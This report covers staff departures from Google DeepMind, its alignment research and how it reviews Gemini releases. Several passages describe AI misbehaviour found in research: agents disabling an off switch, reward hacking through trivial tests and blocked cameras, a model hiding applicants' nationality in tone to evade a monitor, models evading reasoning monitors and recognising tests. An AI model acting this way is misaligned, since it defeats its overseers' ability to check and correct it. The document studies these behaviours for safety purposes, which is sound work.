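| Llion Jones | Sakana AI, 2023 | AI research in Tokyo |

In August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, hired part of Character's research team, and paid for a licence to the company's technology. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion. The two men had left Google three years earlier because it would not release their chatbot. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, but left for OpenAI in June 2026.

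Former Google researchers had long been starting rivals. Sutskever left Google Brain to help found OpenAI in 2015, and Dario Amodei worked there before he co-founded Anthropic. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind in 2023 and co-founded Mistral AI in Paris. Two DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first round, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

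John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him. Earlier in 2026, Jumper and Adler had moved to Code Strike, a team set up to make Google's AI better at programming, which was the company's most urgent product problem.

Dean and Vinyals left in August to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. The company uses AI to run thousands of experiments in parallel. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Alphabet was a founding investor and supplies its computing, so Google may still profit from the work of people it could not keep. By 2 December the company had 43 people and had closed a $1.2 billion funding round that included Alphabet, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist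 Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*.

### How large is the loss?

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. About 12 people joined Google DeepMind for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two did in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. In 2022–23 Google DeepMind made 49% of the ten companies' hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

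The starting ratio of 12 to 1 may exaggerate the fall, because the merger took place in the second quarter of 2023. If Zeki counted Google Brain's staff as new arrivals, that ratio was unusually high. As OpenAI and Anthropic expanded in Europe, the laboratory's share of hiring there would also have fallen, even if it had hired as many people as before.

Nolan also reported that 19.2% of the people who left Google DeepMind specialised in language models, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. These percentages do not establish the net loss of expertise that Nolan inferred, because that also depends on how many people joined and left. If 200 joined and 100 left, for example, the laboratory would have gained about 12 specialists. Its more serious loss was experience, because newcomers cannot quickly replace Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, who had all led work on Gemini. Zeki's count leaves out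 managers and executives.

### Why they left

Staff told Nolan that some colleagues were moving to companies about to list on the stock exchange because their shares might make them rich. This was a realistic hope. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 valued it at about $1.07 trillion, roughly three times its value when Google invested in April. Allowing for the new money Anthropic had raised, its earlier shareholders' stakes had more than doubled in value. Alphabet was already worth trillions, so its shares were unlikely to do the same in seven months. Anthropic's new recruits can no longer expect a gain from its listing, so a fall in departures to Anthropic over the next year would suggest that shares had been a large part of the attraction.

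Carlini's account shows that publication limits mattered to some people. The limits cannot explain most of the moves, because 60% of the people who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, none of which publishes everything it learns about training its best models. Carlini accepted that Anthropic would keep such findings private. He went because it promised to let him publish on security, and he admitted that he had received special treatment.

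A related complaint is that the job had changed. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". That complaint fits Silver and Discovery Loop's founders better than it fits Shazeer, who had once left because Google released products too slowly.

The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro also hurt morale, and some Google employees told Axios that low morale had in turn slowed the model's development (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Burnout may explain why people wanted to leave, but it doesn't explain well why they joined another laboratory in the same race. A few researchers, including Alex Turner in June 2026, resigned over Google's military work. Opposition to that work could be one reason to choose Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms,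 but not OpenAI, which signed a similar deal.

A Google spokesperson said that people regularly move between technology companies. The many earlier departures and Shazeer's return support this. But regular movement does not explain why Google DeepMind now gains so many fewer people for each one it loses than its closest rivals do.

### How Google tries to keep them

Google has offered some researchers large bonuses and extra shares to stay. In Britain, some Google DeepMind contracts also bar staff from working for a competitor for months after they leave, and some senior researchers must wait a full year on paid "garden leave", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). California does not enforce such clauses, so London staff are less free to move than their colleagues in Mountain View.

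The terms, like the embargo on papers, make commercial sense because they keep Google's research from rivals for longer. A researcher who joins a rival takes along knowledge of Google's unpublished work, and in a fast-moving field much of that knowledge is out of date after six months or a year. But a year away from the field can also harm a researcher's career, so the terms may put off some of the people Google wants to hire.

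British contracts also contained a clause that barred staff from criticising Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had resigned over Google's military work, published the clause in October 2026. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce it against people who left, and a few days later the company said it had dropped the lifetime part for new employees. Existing contracts stayed the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. English law voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. It gives much less protection to a researcher who only wants to say that Google blocked a good paper, so there may be more complaints like Carlini's than the public has heard.

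## What has DeepMind's alignment research tried and found?

Google DeepMind's alignment researchers kept publishing after Google tightened its publication rules in 2023, so outsiders can follow their work more closely than most of the laboratory's work. In small experiments, they found that AI models learned to cheat their overseers, and they found a training method that prevents some of the cheating. They also moved away from a popular method of interpreting neural networks after a much simpler one worked better. According to the team, the work applied to Gemini so far is mostly monitoring and testing.

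### Early work

DeepMind has had a team working on AGI safety since 2016. That year, Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, and several co-authors published a list of concrete safety problems that engineers could test. DeepMind's team tested such problems in small games.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind described games set in gridworlds, boards on which a program moves one square at a time. Each game had a reward that the program could see and a performance score that it could not. A gap between the two meant that the program was earning points in a way its designers did not want.

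In one game, a box blocks the shortest path to the goal. The program can push the box into a corner, where it will stay stuck, or take a longer route that leaves the box movable. The quick route earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, and the careful route earns 43 on both, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). A program trained only on the reward therefore learns to jam the box. In another game, one square acts like an operator's off switch, freezing the program in half of all runs, and a button disables the square. A program that leaves the button alone scores 42 when it isn't frozen, while one that makes a detour to press the button scores 38 every time. A program that counts the frozen runs as losses therefore learns to press the button.

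Leike's team tried two reinforcement learning programs, and neither solved the games satisfactorily. Researchers now give the same games to language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, shows the model the board and its possible moves without mentioning a goal or any safety rule.

In 2018 Leike, Legg and others proposed reward modelling, in which a system learns the reward from people's judgements. DeepMind and OpenAI had tested the idea together in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot then trained to score well on its predictions. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for scoring one. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings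 of answers in much the same way. The method fails when raters cannot tell good work from bad, and most of DeepMind's later alignment research tries to solve this problem.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind collected cases of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the designers intended. By 2020 she had about 60. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the arm turned the brick over instead of stacking it.

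In 2022 Rohin Shah, who now leads the safety team, and his colleagues described goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and lost points at every step. Improving the reward would not have fixed this, because the reward was already correct.

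### The 2025 plan

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues published the laboratory's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It deals with harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole, and with AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work. The researchers sorted the risks into four groups by who or what is at fault.

| Risk | What happens | Example | Place in the plan |
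|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm with the system | A hacker gets help to attack a power network | Covered |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives wrong answers that it can tell are wrong but that pass human checks | Covered |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | It overloads a power line that needed maintenance | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
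| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and systems interact badly, with no single one at fault | Competing developers all cut their safety work to keep up | Left to governance |

The plan uses "knowingly" in a loose sense that includes, for instance, a bias that a model picked up in training. To prevent misuse, the plan relies on finding dangerous abilities early and keeping them from bad actors, which Google does under its Frontier Safety Framework.

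There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The developer first tries to train a model whose goals match the developer's. This takes good oversight, meaning reliable judgements of the model's work even when the model is better at it than its judges, and training on a wide enough range of situations for the good behaviour to carry over to new ones. In case this fails, the developer also treats the finished model like an employee it does not fully trust. It limits what the model can reach and has other AI systems monitor it, with monitors that use little computing power passing suspicious cases to better ones that use more. Shah and his colleagues warned that training a model on its monitor's alarms could teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

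The plan assumes that developers will keep building AI in roughly the current way, that AI can surpass human ability, that very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that AI could speed up its own development. It also assumes that abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. The team relies heavily on this last assumption, which lets it test its methods on each generation of models and postpone problems that arise only in much stronger ones.

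Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticized the plan, telling TechCrunch that AGI was too poorly defined for scientists to evaluate rigorously. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta, another critic, said there was no evidence that AI could keep improving itself. His objection is weaker now that Google says its models help build their successors.

A harder objection, from people more worried about AI than the team is, is that a misaligned system could behave well until it was strong enough to get away with misbehaving, so smooth progress up to that point would give no warning. Shah accepts that there is some risk of this. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that he had seen no compelling argument that it would happen by default. He said developers train models on tasks lasting a week at most, so a model that learns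 to cheat should learn to seek quick rewards and is less likely to form the long-term ambitions that would lead it to seek power. That is a reasonable prediction about current training, but developers are lengthening the tasks, which could weaken it.

### Debate

In 2018, before he moved to DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, each trying to convince a judge. The method rests on the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Suppose one copy says that a long calculation comes to 412 and the other says 430. The judge cannot do the calculation, but the second copy can point to the line where the first forgot to carry a digit, and the judge can check that line.

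Early in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues, who were not at DeepMind, tested debate on questions about stories that the judges could not read. They reported that it raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. But the debaters had an artificial advantage, because only they could read the story. A future AI system would also be ahead of people in reasoning and knowledge.

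In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate at Google DeepMind on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images. They used 128 questions from each and about five million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. The researchers compared debate with a judge answering alone and with "consultancy", in which the judge questioned a single model that argued for one answer. That answer was correct half the time.

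Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat the judge working alone when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, though a judge who could read the article did even better. On the other tasks, debate gave the judge little or no advantage over working alone. The researchers called the win over consultancy encouraging but thought consultancy was probably easy to beat, since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

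The clearest evidence for debate came when the models chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally well whether its answer was right or wrong. In a debate, judges were a bit worse at accepting right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Training a model on the judge's verdicts in debates would therefore be less likely to reward its errors. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were stronger, although the gain was smaller than in earlier research. The study did not train any models through debate, which is the intended use, and it used language models as judges in place of people.

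The team has since worked on a weakness in the theory. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but cannot find it. In the newer version, prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to give a probability that each smaller claim is true. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is wrong, but it cannot, because it does not know where the flaw is either.

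In a separate fact-checking study, people did much better when an AI system showed them evidence, but also showing them the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much. The amplified oversight team had hoped to show by the end of 2025 that debate beat strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that most of the team's effort still went into debate experiments, which it had not yet published.

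### MONA: shorter planning

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits what a model can learn to plan, whereas debate tries to improve the judge. It addresses multi-step reward hacks in which each step looks harmless and the overseer never notices the scheme.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that leads to the highest total reward over the rest of the task. With MONA, it learns to choose the action with the highest reward now, plus a score for how useful the overseer expects the action to be later:

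ordinary: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … to the end of the task

MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for this step and the next two, γ discounts later rewards as it did in the Atari program, and a₁ is the overseer's approval. The system can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer approves in advance. If a trick brings a reward ten steps later, training gives the system no credit for setting it up.

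In one experiment, an agent in a gridworld has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box falling in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

Suppose the honest plan takes 5 moves and the cheat takes 15, with γ equal to 1:

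- honest plan: 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95
- cheat: 2 − 15 × 0.01 = 1.85

Ordinary training therefore teaches the agent to cheat. Under MONA, let the overseer's approval be the points it expects the honest plan to earn from the next position. A move along the honest route leaves 4 moves to go, which is worth 0.96. A move towards the camera leaves 6, since the agent would have to come back, and that is worth 0.94:

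- move along the honest route: −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95
- move towards the camera: −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93

In the experiment, agents trained this way did the task honestly instead of blocking the camera, even though the overseer did not know about that trick. Agents that planned further ahead blocked it.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points if its code passed. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA its measured score was lower and its code was better. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how often it would happen in practice.

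In the other experiment, the model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and an AI monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

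The researchers once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the same way. They suspect Gemini already avoided the subject before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a hidden code, but weaker evidence that a monitor will cause it to learn one.

MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that just prints the expected answers. It also failed in the loan experiment when the approval score came from running the task to the end and checking the result, because training then rewarded the model for influencing that result. MONA can also make a system less capable. If AlphaGo had been trained with it, it would probably never have learned the move that baffled experts in its match against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of the time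 and presented it as preparation for much stronger ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and the simple probe

Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside a neural network. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to store more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of features c, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those features:

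c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Dc + d

error = |x − x̂|² + λ × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

M, D, b and d are weights learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the error measures how badly the rebuilt activations x̂ match the originals, and the second is a penalty for using features, equal to λ times their total strength. Suppose x is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. One feature pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5 rebuilds x exactly, with an error of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Two features of strength 3 and 4, one for each number in x, also rebuild it exactly but give an error of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Training therefore favours the single feature, and researchers hope it will correspond to a single idea, such as dogs or legal language.

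The penalty also teaches the network to underestimate the strength of its features. In this example, a strength of 4.95 gives an error of 0.4975, slightly below 0.5. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the design partly to avoid such distortions. The version the team later adopted, called JumpReLU, sets weak features to zero and penalises only the number of features in use, so underestimating their strength does not reduce the penalty.

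In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released a free set of these autoencoders for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. Few university groups could have afforded to train them.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The team compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and flag the request if the total is high enough. A probe takes very little computation to run. The researchers expected a detector built on a few meaningful features to cope better with jailbreaks it had never seen, but the probes were nearly perfect and the autoencoders did worse.

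Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider set of detection tasks. Two of the five authors belonged to the DeepMind team, so this was not a fully independent check. Neither result rules out other uses for sparse autoencoders, which might turn up something nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of its target. The DeepMind team had put much of its effort into the method, but it published the bad result and moved most of its researchers to other work. It now picks practical problems and measures whether knowledge of a model's insides helps to solve them. It has still released a second set of tools, Gemma Scope 2, for outside researchers. The set covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

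### Reading the model's reasoning

People or other AI systems can read the reasoning, or chain of thought, that Gemini models write before they answer. Many researchers doubted that reading it was worth much, because it often leaves out what led to the answer. Shah and Farquhar replied that this mostly happens on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. On hard tasks, which would probably include serious sabotage, a model needs the written steps to get the right answer, so those steps must contain the relevant information.

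The team tested this idea in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. It then devised a measure, opaque serial depth, to indicate how far the argument holds for a new type of model. In 2026 it applied these ideas to DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing one word after another. Developers could switch to such a model for its speed and lose the readable reasoning.

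Shah's median estimate is that monitoring of written reasoning will last four to five years, longer than many researchers expect, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to study this kind of monitoring with Britain's AI Security Institute. If models stop reasoning in readable text, the team expects to rely on AI control, meaning safeguards that should prevent serious harm even if a model is working against its developers.

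### Tests for deception

A deceptive model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. The team's honeypot evaluations therefore use real situations from the model's work and give it a chance to commit sabotage that a well-behaved model would be very unlikely to attempt. Shah and Farquhar think these tests might catch early, clumsy schemers but probably not skilled ones. Another tool, Gram, automatically puts a model through many realistic scenarios, looks for sabotage and investigates its cause.

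Some of the findings were less alarming than they first looked. One model seemed to be protecting itself from shutdown, but the researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions. In another case, Gemini behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the test as a measure of its strategic skill. Researchers usually worry that models will behave better when they recognise a test, which could hide danger, but this result suggests that a bad score may exaggerate it. AI companies have an interest in innocent explanations, so it would help if outsiders could repeat these investigations on Gemini itself.

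The team has made little progress on a general lie detector for AI. To test one, researchers need examples in which they know for certain that a model was being deceptive, and they have few that they trust.

### How much of this reached Gemini?

The table is based on the team's own reports. No outside body has checked them.

| Research | Use in Gemini |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | Part of the safeguards against misuse in the public product |
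| Monitors for agents | Running on AI agents that Google uses internally |
| Tests of stealth and of awareness of being tested | Used in the risk report on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Studies of Gemini's later training | The team works with Gemini's developers, but has not said how much they changed |
| MONA | No reported use; the researchers advised against it for models of the time |
| Debate | No reported use |
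| Sparse autoencoders | No reported use; released as research tools for Gemma |

Most of the methods in use monitor or test Gemini without changing how it is trained. Shah gave Wiblin a practical reason for this. Google has to produce a single set of weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed, languages and following instructions, and a change meant to improve safety can set back any of the others. Filters outside the model are much easier to update. He said the company cares about safety but can do only a few things for it at a time, so outsiders would do better to think of it as apathetic than as hostile.

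This explains why good research may wait a long time, but it also means that safety competes with every other demand on Gemini. Shah's team does not run the Gemini programme. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) admitted that their focus on future systems had probably made them late to some useful work on current ones. They have since formed a group called Deep Alignment to work directly on Gemini's training, and they expect their safeguards against misaligned agents to become essential soon.

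### People and computing power

Google does not publish the team's size. In 2024 one of its members said it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, after growing 39% in 2023. Even 50 people would have been less than 1% of the laboratory's staff in 2025. The count leaves out people who work on Gemini's everyday safety, its resistance to attack, or Google's security, some of whom also help guard against misaligned AI. In December 2025 Shah said his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

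The team says it has enough computing power, though it gives no figures. In early 2025 it said that none of its projects was short of computing, and that a given percentage increase in staff would be worth about ten times as much as the same increase in computing. In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah still mentioned "substantial amounts of compute". Both statements come from job advertisements, which tend to present the employer favourably, and a small team can have all the computing it needs without having much. The shortage of people is easier to believe, since Farquhar and Shah were recruiting in every area of their work a month after Alex Turner, one of the main contributors to the 2025 plan, resigned.

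## Who decides whether a Google model is safe to release?

Alignment researchers help test each Gemini model, and Google DeepMind's internal Launch Review forum approves it before release. Google has said little publicly about who sits on the forum or who could overrule it, and its main written policy on dangerous models, the Frontier Safety Framework, leaves this unclear too. No outside body had a general power to pull a Gemini model from sale until August 2026, when the European Commission gained that power in the EU.

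### Oversight before the merger

Google's early attempts at oversight after the 2014 ethics board gave nobody a veto. In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics & Society, led by Verity Harding and Sean Legassick. Its six outside fellows included Nick Bostrom and James Manyika, who now heads Google Research. The unit's job was to study AI's effects on society, not to approve DeepMind's own systems.

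Google's outside advisory council of March 2019 had eight members, who were supposed to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council before it ever met.

The Ethical AI team, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led inside Google Research, was closer to the technology. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. The paper argued that such models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text and wrote fluently enough to mislead readers. Gebru asked who had objected and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation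 immediately, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean wrote that the paper had ignored relevant research. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved files outside the company. The team had no formal power over releases, and Google's managers could block its papers and remove its leaders.

### The bodies in charge now

Google DeepMind has since set up permanent internal groups.

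| Body | Who sits on it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Internal reviewers; Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, were its chairs in March 2026 | Evaluates projects against the AI Principles and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Not public | Approves releases of models |
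| AGI Futures Council | Members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board | Complements the launch reviews |

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes the first council's work as evaluating, advising and partnering, which suggests that it can object to a project but not stop it. The AGI Safety Council can only make recommendations, according to Google DeepMind (2025). In its update on responsible AI, Google (2026) gave only the Launch Review forum the power of approval. Other forums review the applications that Google builds on its models, so a model and a product that uses it can pass separate reviews.

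All these groups are part of the company whose models they judge. Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say in the laboratory and must also get Gemini into Google's products, could probably overrule the forum, and Pichai could overrule him. The AGI Futures Council gives some of Alphabet's directors insight into the subject, which is an improvement on earlier arrangements, but Google has not claimed that the council votes on individual models.

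There is no public example of Google blocking a model's release on safety grounds. Google did shelve Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, but its engineers blamed the delays on weak coding, not on safety tests. An internal forum may have sent models back for more work without announcing it.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The framework covers severe risks, while other rules cover ordinary faults such as false answers. It centers on critical capability levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added protection. The newest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds at which the harm could be significant.

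| Area | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tracked | Help people with few or moderate resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None given |
| The same weapons | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
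| Harmful manipulation | Critical, still exploratory | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough to threaten human control | None given |
| Speeding up AI research | Critical | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Critical | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

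The security numbers follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting a model's weights from theft. Level 2+ adds measures against dishonest employees and well-funded criminals. Google tests a new frontier model before its first outside release, roughly as follows.

1. Staff work out how the model could contribute to severe harm. For cyberattacks, they studied several damaging cases, asked experts what each step had cost, and estimated how much AI could reduce the cost, according to Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro.
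2. They run early-warning tests. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that a determined user would give it, because a weak test could make it look safer than it is.
3. They compare the results with an alert threshold, set below the critical level to leave time to react. Suppose the critical level corresponded to solving 80% of a set of tasks, and new models gained about 15 points between assessments. The threshold would have to be 65% or lower, or a model could pass the critical level before anyone tested again.
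4. A model that reaches the threshold needs a response plan. This usually means stronger safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users and tightening security. If staff conclude that the critical level is still distant, they may raise the threshold instead.
5. For a model at a critical level, staff write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. What the framework calls "the appropriate governance function" then decides.

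Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google released the model with safeguards.

When Google judges a model's remaining risk, its rules allow it to consider whether other companies already sell a similarly capable model with weaker protections, because its own release would then add little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges part of this problem, writing that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

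The framework also leaves Google free to continue training a model that has reached a critical level. The safeguards against misuse apply only to outside releases. The safeguards against a model that might undermine human control also apply to high-risk uses inside Google, but not to further development.

A later version of a model needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. This rule matters more now that Google releases models so quickly.

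A researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, wrote in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework's section on governance is thin. The section states that responsibilities and escalation procedures exist, but does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher also found no explanation of how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, although that is the only difference between the two levels for weapons.

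### What each version changed

Google DeepMind has published four versions since 2024.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Set critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Added recommended security for each level and an approach to deceptive models |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation and sharpened the definitions of the critical levels |
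| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added tracked levels, raised security against misuse to 2+ and joined misalignment with AI research |

*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the four areas in the first version of the framework. In its post on version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) promised to decide explicitly whether a risk was acceptable. On the whole, Google has made the framework stricter and easier to follow, but it has not moved any of the decisions outside the company.

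### How Argon went through it

Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In them, Google applies the framework in more detail than it had for earlier models.

Google sorted the risks into misuse and loss of control, where a model might act against its developers. It tested Argon's raw abilities, then tested the safeguards separately by trying to get around them. The contents of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also list checks, in the tests for biological and chemical weapons, on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. Outside organisations tested Argon in all three areas of misuse.

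Google concluded that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information and the tracked level for stealth. "Approaching" is looser than the framework's wording, which asks whether a model has reached a level, and it lets Google add safeguards without saying that a model has reached one.

The report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although some parts were becoming automated. Six weeks later Kavukcuoglu credited Google's progress partly to models that help build their successors. Both statements can be true, because models can help without making progress much faster. But Google has a reason to play down the speed-up in a safety report, because a large one would call for much tighter security.

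The safeguards include filters on users' prompts and Argon's answers, monitors that read its reasoning, and a team that responds to alerts from agents. Google gave Argon to cyber defenders first, through the Fairwind Program, and took part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials early access, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the safety work on 13 October.

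In his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but often could not tell what its scores meant. He also accused Google of spin for comparing Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with 3.8 Flash, so that Argon always won. Google's practical decisions had seemed reasonable to him so far, but he warned that broad judgements of this kind work only in a company with a strong safety culture.

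His review also highlighted evidence that Argon is harder to test than earlier models. It notices far more often that it is being tested. In one piece of reasoning, it rejected a trick because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaves well for that reason might not do so when it thinks nobody is watching. Argon could often hide its intentions from monitors that read its reasoning, but doing so made it worse at hard tasks, which fits the alignment team's argument for monitoring.

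Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that, with Carbon, alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80% during coding work at Google. That is encouraging, but Google measured the fall internally, and without the number of alerts, outsiders cannot tell how many remained.

### The late model card

Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the model card in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, while Mitchell and Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. They wanted developers to publish a short account of how a model performs for different groups of people and which uses it is unsuitable for. AI companies adopted model cards and later added the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

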